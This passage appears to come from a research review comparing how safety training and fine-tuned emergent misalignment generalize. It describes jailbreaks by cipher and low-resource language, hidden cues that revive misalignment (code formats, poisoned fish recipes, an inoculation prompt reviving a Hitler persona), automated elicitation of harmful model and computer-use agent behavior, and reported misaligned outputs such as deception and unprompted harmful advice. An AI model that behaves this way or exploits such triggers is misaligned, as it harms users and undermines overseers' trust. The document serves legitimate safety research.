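Natural languages avoid that problem because a model learns them in pretraining, so researchers can test it without teaching it anything. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, 2026) tested three downloadable models on the same harmful requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by how much text each has in a large collection of web pages, and collected one answer to each request.

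The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text, such as English and Japanese, 78.9% in a middle group that included Arabic and Korean, and 43.9% in languages with little text, such as Swahili and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in this last group, so the drop was not caused by a general reluctance to answer wearing off. Gemma 2 9B still refused 70.3% of harmful requests in the last group, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 28.8%.

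An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the person asking. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) counts refusals separately from answers that fail to do the task. In four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, while answers that failed to do the task rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. A researcher who looked only at harmful answers would have mistaken the models' lower competence in those languages for greater safety.

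Aziz and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside their models that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, though more weakly in languages that are not well covered. Artificially strengthening this pattern restored many refusals. They infer that the models often detect the harm but fail to refuse. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) disputes how much the models detect. When the harmless prompts used for comparison more closely resembled harmful ones, the score for telling the two apart fell by 0.20 to 0.42 in languages with little text and by less than 0.04 in well-covered languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Both studies accept that refusals go missing, but they disagree about the cause.

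*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training in English did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, but that safety transferred better between similar languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish.

Earlier tests by Broomfield and colleagues, on models from 2024 and before, gave more mixed results. On average, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time when the text came in one message and 24.1% when the same text was spread over several. The differences were larger on individual requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages, and 8.3% worked only in a single message. Translating text requests into Welsh or Tamil made most of the models less safe, but two Gemini models resisted every translated request. Putting instructions into several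 images instead of one raised the average success rate from 16.4% to 28.4%.

### Whether choosing a transformation is already a search

Someone who thinks the asymmetry comes from measurement might reply that choosing a substitution cipher to test safety training is a mild form of adversarial search, since researchers already knew that encoded prompts get past that training. This would be true even if every request then counts toward the average.

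Li, Sovrano and colleagues answer that they chose their transformation without regard to how well it worked as an attack, and used it for every question. They did not try many ciphers and report the worst. When they taught Llama 3 8B two other kinds of cipher, the harmful rates were 73.3% and 66.7%, compared with 67.7% for the original. Picking the most harmful of the three would have added about 6 percentage points to a rise of more than 60.

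The choice of encoding mattered more for Gemini 3 Flash. An encoding borrowed from a published jailbreak, FlipAttack, produced a harmful rate of 23.3%, about half the rate with the substitution cipher. All of these encodings belong to a narrow subset of the ways to rewrite a sentence. Formal wording, spelling mistakes and summaries also preserve meaning, and the average harmful rate over those might be much lower. The cipher results estimate only how safe the models are on prompts written in cipher, and there is no agreed distribution of unfamiliar forms to average over.

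The language results are less open to this objection. Aziz and colleagues chose languages by the amount of text on the web and reported all 23, including those in which the models did well. They did choose to study languages after others had found that safety was weaker in some of them. But hundreds of millions of people speak the languages in the two weaker groups, and a request in Swahili is an ordinary prompt for a Swahili speaker.

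At the other extreme, *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (Long, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that discovers and refines "language games", rule-based ways of disguising text. Defenses trained on one such game failed against versions with only minimal changes. Because the system keeps improving its games, its success rates should be grouped with those of other adaptive attacks. The finding about minimal changes still shows how little a prompt's form has to differ from the training data before a defense can fail.

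*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting how consistently a model behaves across rewordings with the same meaning, and how much its behavior differs between known and new attacks. Readers would then see results for a range of prompts instead of a single hand-picked one.

If we discount results because their prompts were selected, we should do so for measurements of both safety and misalignment. GPT-4o's best-known misalignment rate comes from eight selected questions on which the effect is unusually strong. Applying a fixed cipher to every request in a set involves no more searching than selecting those questions did.

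### New subjects and new forms

If the contrast came from how it was measured, it would be expected to shrink under matched tests, unless safety-trained models often complied with harmful requests in unfamiliar wordings that nobody had selected for success. Several small models did roughly that when the requests were in ciphers or in languages with little text. These models therefore fail often across whole kinds of input, so jailbreaks are not just rare accidents found by determined search. An attacker only needs to know which kinds of input work.

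However, the published rates of emergent misalignment come almost entirely from plain-English questions about new subjects. Safety training also generalizes well to new subjects. A few thousand training pairs reduced harmful answers in categories they hardly covered, and training on advice about other people's dilemmas changed how Claude acted when it faced its own. The usual contrast therefore compares how misalignment spreads to new subjects with how safety training fails on new forms of prompt.

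Misalignment also seems to spread less to prompts that differ in form from the training data, since training on insecure code changed conversation much less than training on bad advice did. To compare safety and misalignment fairly, a researcher could fine-tune one model on refusals and another on harmful advice, both in English, and then test both in Yoruba or in cipher. Safety would generalize more narrowly than misalignment only if the refusals declined faster than the harmful advice.

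## Misaligned models measured by adversarial search

To measure misalignment the way they measure safety, researchers would have to choose prompts that elicit it instead of asking a fixed set of questions.

In the original insecure-code study, Betley and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by rewriting their questions to resemble coding tasks, for example by putting them into a Python template. Prompts that evoked the coding context raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

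Dubiński and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models that seem aligned on the standard questions. They call misalignment "conditional" if it appears only when the prompt contains cues that resemble the training data.

### Insecure code diluted with ordinary chat

Harmful examples that slip into real training data are usually a small part of a much larger set, and some researchers have proposed deliberately diluting them as a remedy for emergent misalignment. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the original insecure code and ordinary requests for help answered by GPT-4.1. The share of insecure code ranged from 0% to 100%, and they trained each model at least three times on each mixture.

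Every model answered each of the standard eight questions 100 times. The test was then repeated with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, the form in which a program stores text. This instruction contains no harmful request, but it shares some features with the insecure-code examples.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, Python string format |
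|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Replacing a tenth of GPT-4o's insecure training code with ordinary chat cut its rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions from 20% to almost zero. With the formatting instruction, GPT-4o's rate was almost as high when 20% of the training data was insecure code as when 90% was. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers in that format.

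Only a narrow range of prompt forms set off the misalignment, but the bad answers covered the usual wide range of subjects, including harmful advice and extreme political views. Safety training showed a similar pattern in the tests with ciphers and translations, where it carried over to new subjects better than to new forms.

Dubiński and colleagues found that three other prompts also raised GPT-4o's rate: a template for a web application, a fill-in-the-blank variable, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The note had a smaller effect than the templates. The researchers also reproduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, a downloadable Chinese model.

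Results for individual questions did not always follow the average. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, for example, the cued misalignment rate did not rise steadily with the share of insecure code, and on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained six models instead of three at several of the shares to check that this was not noise. A tester who used only the worst question could therefore rank two mixtures differently from one who averaged all eight questions.

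### Poisoned fish recipes

A cue can also be a topic, such as fish. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisoned recipes. They then tested the models on the eight questions and on a version of each about fish or the sea.

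With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing boat and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. For a seafood dinner party with historical figures, the rate was 1.4%. The ordinary versions of these three questions produced no misaligned answers. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while the model trained only on insecure code did worse.

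Dilution hid the misalignment less completely in GPT-4.1. Even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave some misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions, and it gave more as the poisoned share rose.

### Repairing a misaligned model

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment may try to remove it with further training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code alone, then trained them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions was close to zero (the researchers give both 0% and 0.1%). With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41%, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer in this test.

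The difference shows that the repair was incomplete, but the remaining effect is tiny. The 0.41% rate is about ten of 2,400 answers, 800 from each of three training runs. GPT-4o trained on the mixture with 90% insecure code had a rate of 25.0% under the same instruction. The repair data were plain chats, yet almost all of the improvement seems to have carried over to the coding format.

This result is more favorable to good training than the phrase "conditional misalignment" might suggest, and it shows that the order of training matters. A model trained on a mixture has to keep writing insecure code throughout, so it can reduce its errors by learning to behave badly in coding contexts and well elsewhere. In a separate repair stage, nothing rewards the model for keeping the bad behavior, and it may forget much of it.

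More realistic training has left larger gaps. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the models no longer showed the resulting misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which they acted as agents.

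### Training prompts that excuse the behavior

Another remedy changes the prompts in the training data so that the bad behavior seems acceptable or expected. Betley and colleagues' control data, in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, works this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data seven times and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added a sentence about preparing class materials and a note that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With the same additions, versions trained on secure code still gave almost no misaligned answers.

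The effect barely appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. Apparent intent may still matter, as Betley and colleagues inferred, but some misalignment can remain even when the training prompts include a harmless explanation, at least in GPT-4.1.

Inoculation prompting applies the idea more systematically. The developer adds a fixed instruction to the training examples that explains the bad behavior, then removes it when the model is in use. This is meant to tie the behavior to the instruction so that training doesn't change the model's general character. MacDiarmid's team reported that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning experiments.

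Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They then tested it with other system prompts, including one that called it truth-seeking and one that encouraged it to be blunt and politically incorrect. The model showed misalignment under the benign prompts, especially often under the politically incorrect one. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. Across their tests of inoculated models, the rate of misalignment reached 31%.

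An experiment with a different dataset shows how hard the cues can be to predict. The data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. The researchers also trained ten GPT-4.1 models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of these models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%.

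An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also revived the persona at a substantial rate. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some versions of the model never claimed to be Hitler while others did 90% of the time, although the versions differed only in the random details of training. The effect was much weaker on the eight standard questions, where 6% of answers were misaligned without a system prompt and 13% with the original instruction. A differently worded inoculation prompt left a cue that worked only when the test prompt was very similar to the inoculation prompt.

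Some training methods reduced these effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an instruction that explained the behavior. When they restored the instruction for the test, the misalignment rate was 21.6% if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written its own. Including written-out reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training data lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

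### Informed probing and blind search

Dubiński and colleagues used their knowledge of the training data to choose their cues. They think that someone without this knowledge would be unlikely to guess the cues, and that trying every possible cue may not be practical. Their results don't show how much misalignment a search without this knowledge would find with the same number of prompts.

Jailbreakers also start out knowing that developers train models to refuse plain harmful requests, and they share tricks that have worked on other models. This public knowledge applies to almost every chatbot, while the cue for conditional misalignment depends on what one developer put into one dataset. A fair comparison of worst cases would have to start the search for jailbreaks and the search for cues with similar information.

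Whether a cue makes a test worst-case also depends on who uses the model. A request to format an answer as a Python string is rare in casual conversation but normal for a programmer. If a company puts every question inside a code template, the misalignment rate measured with the cue would be a better estimate of that company's average than the rate measured without it.

Conversely, the standard questions may contain cues for some models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the prompts in three datasets (bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and insecure code) while keeping the content. The format alone could make a large difference to how much misalignment the training produced.

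This supports the online critic's point that training on bad advice closely resembles the standard test. Models trained on bad advice have higher misalignment rates than models trained on insecure code, and the familiar format could explain part of that gap even if both kinds of training generalize equally broadly.

### The ceiling problem

A searcher who may use any prompt can tell a model to play a villain, finish a murderer's diary or repeat a hateful sentence. Almost any model will then produce text that a judge would call misaligned if it saw only the answer. This creates the ceiling problem, where a misaligned model and its untuned parent could both score close to 100% and the test would no longer distinguish them.

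Investigator agents, language models trained to write prompts that make another model show a chosen behavior, can push ordinary models close to that ceiling. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained theirs in three stages:

1. They collected prompts and the target model's responses, then trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the response.
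2. They had the investigator write several prompts for each desired response, and trained it to prefer the ones that made that response more likely.
3. They repeated the second stage with a penalty for strategies the investigator had already found, because it tended to settle on asking the target to repeat the text.

For behaviors described in general terms, a second model wrote a response that fit the description, and the investigator then looked for a prompt that would produce it. In each test, the investigator wrote 25 candidate prompts and submitted the one that made the desired response most likely.

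The main target was Llama 3.1 8B, which nobody had fine-tuned to be misaligned. The investigator got it to comply with all 50 harmful requests in a standard set. Li and colleagues also drew up 3,804 descriptions of disordered behavior from a psychiatric manual, such as having intrusive thoughts and suppressing them through repetitive actions. The investigator elicited about 81% of these behaviors and got the model to support about 85% of a set of common misconceptions.

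A misaligned version of Llama could not exceed 100% on the harmful requests, and it could score at most 19 percentage points above the ordinary model on the disordered behaviors. Li and colleagues did not test such a version, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would score that high. But even a model that constantly misbehaved on ordinary questions would have little room to look worse than the ordinary model on this test.

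A high score also need not mean misalignment, as some of the successful prompts show. One told the model to pretend to be an evil criminal mastermind. In another, a user described being bitten by a vampire and feeling their blood change, and the model explained how a vampire's saliva rewrites DNA. The judge counted this as support for the belief that vampire bites turn people into vampires, but the model may only have been continuing a story.

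Asking a model to play a villain is a legitimate way to attack its refusal training, because the model should withhold dangerous instructions even in a role. A test of misalignment usually measures whether the model does harm that nobody requested. If the prompt requests the harm, the test measures obedience or acting ability instead. The system prompt about a malicious, evil assistant has this defect, so Dubiński and colleagues put more weight on the benign prompts.

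Limiting the searcher to fluent language does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues rewarded natural wording, and their jailbreaks contained at most 128 tokens, but a request to play a criminal can be short and fluent. The limit has to cover what the prompt asks for, which is the constraint on alignment auditing that yongzx quotes from Miles Wang.

### Propensity bounds on realistic prompts

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that took part in the investigator work, has trained agents to search for failures within realistic prompts. Serious failures on such prompts may be so rare that an agent never sees one. If the agent is rewarded only for finding these failures, it then has nothing to learn from.

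*3b1b Talent*, a page on 3Blue1Brown's mathematics education site, describes Transluce's solution, the propensity bound (PRBO). PRBO is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses fit a plain-language description. The agent uses it to guide its search. Transluce tried this on downloadable Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

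A bound of this kind could reveal a difference between a misaligned model and its parent even when both almost always behave well. But if a search gives a lower bound of 1% for the parent and 5% for the misaligned model, the parent's true rate could still be higher, because its bound may be looser. To conclude that the misaligned model is worse on those prompts, a researcher would also need an upper bound for the parent or a direct estimate from sampling.

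### Searches over categories of ordinary questions

Even a realistic prompt may have its effect only because of odd wording that no user will ever repeat. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of questions instead of single prompts. A category might contain every question in Chinese about family roles.

One model proposes categories, and another writes realistic questions within each. The target model answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates a principle, such as that the assistant should not be sexist. If x₁ to x_k are the questions and y₁ to y_k the answers, the usual score for category c is the mean rating,

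R(c) = [r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_k, y_k)] ÷ k.

A filter gives the minimum rating to questions that explicitly ask for bad behavior, such as requests for a sexist joke or a villain's speech, so the search cannot succeed by using them.

The search averages over the questions in each category and then takes the maximum over categories, whereas ASR@N takes the maximum first and then averages. A single unusual prompt can make a goal count as achieved under ASR@N, but it can raise a category's mean only slightly. A high category score is therefore better evidence than a high ASR@N that ordinary users will encounter the failure.

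Rahn and colleagues developed two search methods. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories of questions, and leaves the model that writes the questions unchanged so that the questions stay natural. The second keeps a pool of the questions that drew the worst answers and uses a strong language model to identify what they have in common. It then tests new questions from the resulting category, related categories and random categories, and updates the pool.

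Rahn and colleagues tested seven ordinary models against 12 principles. Both methods found higher-scoring categories than random sampling with the same number of questions, and the second usually improved faster. Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when users asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of future technology. GPT-4.1 Mini recommended illegal weapons in lists of prison survival items, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses.

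Some answers in these categories were harmless, such as a list of prison essentials that recommended mental resilience and trustworthy friends. The categories also show that a search limited to innocent questions can find misaligned answers even in an ordinary model. A bad category found in a misaligned model is evidence about its fine-tuning only if the parent model does better on comparable categories.

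### Benign instructions to computer-use agents

An agent that operates a computer can do harm through its actions as well as its answers. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AutoElicit to search for benign instructions that lead such agents to cause damage. In one example, a user asks for an account with limited privileges, and the agent changes the login settings for the whole system, which makes every account easier to attack.

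AutoElicit starts from tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. Given a task and the state of the computer, a language model proposes a plausible harm and makes a small change to the instruction that might cause it. The agent then carries out the new instruction. If no harm results, AutoElicit revises the instruction based on a record of the agent's actions and tries again. Each revision has to stay realistic and benign.

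The researchers produced 361 starting instructions, some for operating-system tasks and others for tasks involving several applications. The search led Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm starting from up to 72.5% of the operating-system instructions and 60.8% of the multi-application ones. Human reviewers checked successful cases and confirmed 117 instructions, many of which also caused harm when the researchers gave them to other agents.

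These rates do not show how often Haiku causes damage in normal use, because the language model chose starting points where harm seemed plausible and AutoElicit revised the instruction based on what went wrong. The rates resemble an attack success rate over several attempts, except that the attacker is not allowed to ask for anything bad.

The failures also differ from emergent misalignment. Jones and colleagues looked mainly for security damage caused by an agent misreading an ambiguous instruction. They excluded simple slips, such as clicking the wrong button, by checking whether the agent's written reasoning showed a deliberate plan to take the harmful step. But an agent can plan such a step because it misunderstood the user, without any general hostility.

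The 72.5% figure suggests that the ceiling problem can remain even when a search is limited to benign instructions. That limit removes explicit requests for harm, but a strong enough search can still bring an ordinary model's score close to the maximum. The number of attempts has to be small enough, or the limits tight enough, that a worse model could still score higher.

### The same search on a misaligned model and its parent

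The most direct test would be to run the same automated search, with the same limits and budget, on an emergently misaligned model and on the model it came from. Published examples of this comparison are hard to find.

The inoculation experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closest, because it used the same hand-picked system prompts on inoculated models, the original GPT-4.1 and versions trained on secure code. If we scored each model by its worst result under the benign prompts, the inoculated models would still clearly differ from the others. This is good evidence that a modest search does not always erase the difference between a misaligned model and its parent.

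However, the researchers chose those prompts with the inoculated models in mind. A search on the original GPT-4.1 might have found other innocent prompts on which it does badly, as Rahn and colleagues did for several ordinary models. The experiment shows that the fine-tuning created new weaknesses, but it cannot show how the two models compare when each is given its own worst innocent prompt.

Several newer tools could help fill the gap. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation. The collection tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviors, so it could show whether a blind search finds what informed probing finds. But because the researchers implanted these behaviors on purpose, a method that finds them might still miss the side effects of narrow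 fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that write their own prompts to find behavioral differences between two models. Earlier comparisons mostly used a fixed set of prompts, which can miss rare differences. Such an agent could avoid much of the ceiling problem, because a prompt that makes both models misbehave equally would not count as a difference.

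Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* amplifies the difference between a model before and after training to make rare effects of the training easier to see. If a behavior appears in the amplified version, a researcher would still have to measure how often the real model shows it. The same applies to the altered models that Angell and colleagues used to study rare harmful answers.

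## Where fine-tuned misalignment fails to appear

Jailbreakers look for prompts on which safety, a trained trait, fails to appear. In an emergently misaligned model, the trained trait is misalignment, so treating the two traits alike would mean looking for prompts on which the model behaves well. We call this search the mirror test.

Emergent misalignment quickly fails the mirror test if the test is applied strictly. If a question draws a misaligned answer 20% of the time, three attempts will include at least one good answer 99% of the time. Even if the rate were 80%, about 21 attempts would give the same chance of a good answer. Safety training can last far longer under repeated sampling, as it did for most of the harmful requests put to Phi-4 10,000 times each. By this standard, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o has not acquired a robust trait.

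The strict version is of little use for measuring generalization, because it only means that the misalignment rate is below 100%. It is more informative to look for whole kinds of prompt on which the fine-tuned model does about as well as its parent. These would be the counterpart of ciphers and Swahili, on which some safety-trained models do badly.

Fine-tuned misalignment may largely fail to appear even on some of the eight standard questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. They also calculated the average alignment score for each question, where 100 is fully aligned. When asked for its wish, the insecure-code model averaged 65.9 and the secure-code model 98.0. The two models scored much closer together on the questions associated with the medicine cabinet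 and hitman answers, which are among the best-known examples of emergent misalignment. The averages were 94.9 and 97.4 for the bored user, and 91.4 and 93.5 for the user fed up with their husband.

### Refusals after training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues used harmful requests to compare their insecure-code models with jailbreak-tuned models, which they had fine-tuned to comply with such requests. According to yongzx, 98% of the conversations in the jailbreak-tuned models' training data were harmless. In the other 2%, the assistant complied with a harmful request, such as a request to explain how to extract poison from a nightshade plant.

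The jailbreak-tuned models complied with the requests, although they had not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually kept refusing. In the 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans said that the insecure-code model "just does not act like a jailbroken model".

Refusals changed little in Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, which used StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, along with tests of other behavior. One of these, Machiavelli, measures how often a model breaks ethical norms in fictional social situations. Higher scores are better on all of these tests.

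| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Ethical conduct (Machiavelli) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |

Training on insecure code nearly halved the score on the deception test but lowered refusals by less than one percentage point. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that deception changed most because handing over insecure code without a warning is itself deceptive. Jailbreak-tuning lowers refusals much more. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it reduced refusal rates on StrongREJECT by 62.3% in ordinary chat models and 45.3% in reasoning models.

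A researcher who used only the standard safety test would therefore conclude that the misalignment from insecure code is narrow, because it does not extend to the most obviously harmful prompts. The result also counts in favor of safety training, because thousands of examples of insecure code left GPT-4o's refusals almost intact. By contrast, far fewer examples of compliance can remove many of a model's refusals.

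Harmful requests may be a poor test for this trait, because an assistant that tends to harm its user would not necessarily help the user harm others. That would explain why bad advice and deception increase while refusals stay the same. However, the insecure-code model also recommended a hitman to someone who had not asked for one, so its misbehavior is not limited to harming the user.

The claim that jailbreak-tuned models are not broadly misaligned is less secure, because the jailbreak-tuned and insecure-code versions of GPT-4o had nearly equal misalignment rates on the 48 pre-registered questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) may help explain this. It tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. The model scored 7% for misalignment, but its bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting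 suicide to a vulnerable user. Willingness to comply can therefore produce a misalignment rate of several percent without a general change of character, and telling the two apart requires checking how the bad answers are spread across questions.

Emergent misalignment sometimes comes with weaker refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that, in the EMERGE tests, fine-tuning on bad answers often made models more willing to grant dangerous requests. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the rate of dangerous answers rose from about 10% to 68% for Ministral 3 14B and from about 8% to 34% for Llama 3.3 70B, but by only three percentage points for Gemma 4 31B. Most of these datasets contain wrong advice or wrong answers to questions, so the results do not contradict the finding of stable refusals in GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code, but they show that it may not hold for other models and datasets.

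Some behaviors changed much more than others. The mean EMERGE score over all models and datasets was 0.429 for deception, 0.175 for dangerous content and 0.042 for CBRN weapons.

### Distance from the training data

If misalignment reaches some prompts and not others, a researcher may be able to predict which ones. Mingxuan Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, published in August 2026. They measured how far each test prompt lies from the fine-tuning data inside the model, before any fine-tuning takes place:

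1. They ran the original model on the prompts in the fine-tuning dataset and recorded its activations, the long list of numbers that represents a text inside the model, at one of the middle layers.
2. They averaged these lists to get the centroid, a single point at the center of the dataset.
3. They ran the original model on the test prompt and recorded its activations at the same layer.
4. They calculated the cosine similarity between this list and the centroid, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The distance is 1 minus this number.

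The researchers drew 2,000 candidate test prompts at random from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A small model instructed to be evil answered each one, and the researchers kept the 822 prompts for which a judge scored the answer above 50 out of 100 for harmfulness. This removed prompts that gave even a malicious model little opportunity to do harm.

They then fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each fine-tuned model answered every test prompt once, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for harmfulness. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and compared each group's distance with its average score.

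Answers became less harmful as distance from the training data increased. The mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness fell with every step away. For the same models before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the prompts alone don't explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared in the four insecure-code models tested on all 2,000 unfiltered messages.

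The figure of −0.73 is for groups of prompts, and averaging within groups removes much of the variation between individual prompts. The researchers also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For Gemma 3 27B trained on insecure code, using straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation, apparently because that distance mostly reflected the overall size of the activations.

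The scores are uncertain. The researchers rated 200 answers by hand, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the judge's, which is moderate agreement. Two other judge models agreed with GPT-5.4 about equally well. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide a relationship with distance, but a bias toward scoring certain kinds of prompt as more harmful could create one. The same judge also scored the answers from before fine-tuning, and the near-zero correlation there makes such a bias less likely.

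Some prompts, such as a request for a poem, also leave the model more freedom than others, such as a request to translate a sentence. For the three advice datasets, the more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so prompts near the training data may have drawn worse answers because they left more room for them. For insecure code, there was no strong relationship between open-endedness and closeness to the training data, so open-endedness alone cannot explain the pattern there.

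In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for individual questions. They used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers to each question would be afterward. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. They conclude that the questions and the original model matter, but that much of the outcome depends on the particular fine-tuning data.

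Schreiber and Goldstein's work on open models also fits the idea that misalignment weakens with distance from the training domain. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced consistent misalignment in only 2 of their 12 models, but fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced it in all 12. Their benchmark asks about harm and human safety, which are much closer to medicine than to programming. On TruthfulQA, which is further from medical recklessness, only 7 of the 12 medically trained models got worse.

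Li's team also compared the insecure-code models with original models instructed to be evil. On the unfiltered messages, the instructed models gave more harmful answers on average (50 out of 100, compared with 28), but the mean correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure code was only −0.08. The team argues that fine-tuning therefore does something different from switching the model to an evil character. But the correlation varied widely among the instructed models, from −0.66 for one to +0.69 for another. Harmfulness under an evil instruction did not consistently fade with distance from the insecure code, but there is no reason to expect it to, because the instructed models never trained on that code.

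### Rewriting the same data in another format

To measure the effect of training format, Li's team rewrote three datasets without changing their content. In the original unpopular-tastes dataset, a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and it says it is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favorite kind of music, and the assistant writes code that returns the same sentence. The team rewrote bad medical advice as code in a similar way. They also rewrote insecure code as prose, so that a user asks for advice on a programming problem and the assistant recommends the flawed solution in words.

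On the eight standard questions, the code versions produced less misalignment than the conversational versions for every model and dataset tested, with an average drop of 52.5%. This further suggests that bad advice leads to higher rates of misalignment partly because of its format.

The standard questions are conversational, so changing the training data to code also makes it less similar to the test. Some of the misalignment in models trained on code may appear only when the prompt looks like code, as it did when researchers added coding cues to the questions. The drop therefore does not show that these models acquired half as much misalignment overall. To find out, researchers would have to test models trained on each kind of data with both conversational and code-like prompts.

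Format also affects the models' internal activations. Earlier researchers had found a direction in a model's activations that they could strengthen or remove to make misaligned answers more or less common, and it was much the same after training on different datasets. Li's team confirmed this for Qwen2.5 32B, where the directions from training on bad medical advice and on unpopular tastes had a similarity of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the team rewrote the unpopular tastes as code, the similarity fell to −0.12.

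In Olmo 3.1 32B, removing the direction learned from bad medical advice lowered the medical model's misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction learned from insecure code raised that rate to 15.3%. This complicates the view that all narrow fine-tuning leads to the same general form of misalignment.

### Random endings

Li's team also tested misaligned models by adding random tokens to the end of prompts, instead of optimizing the added tokens as GCG does. They made 200 versions of each of the eight questions, adding one or a few tokens to each version, and sampled 30 answers per version.

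Across four fine-tuned models, the average spread in harmfulness between answers to versions of the same question ranged from 51.5 to 74.1 points out of 100, even though the versions differed little in meaning. A searcher could therefore get much better or much worse behavior from these models by choosing which nonsense to use.

Distance from the training data hardly predicted the effects of different endings. The correlations were between −0.06 and −0.12 for the three models tested for this. Distance was not much better at predicting the effects of paraphrases. It seems to capture differences in prompts' topics but miss small differences in wording.

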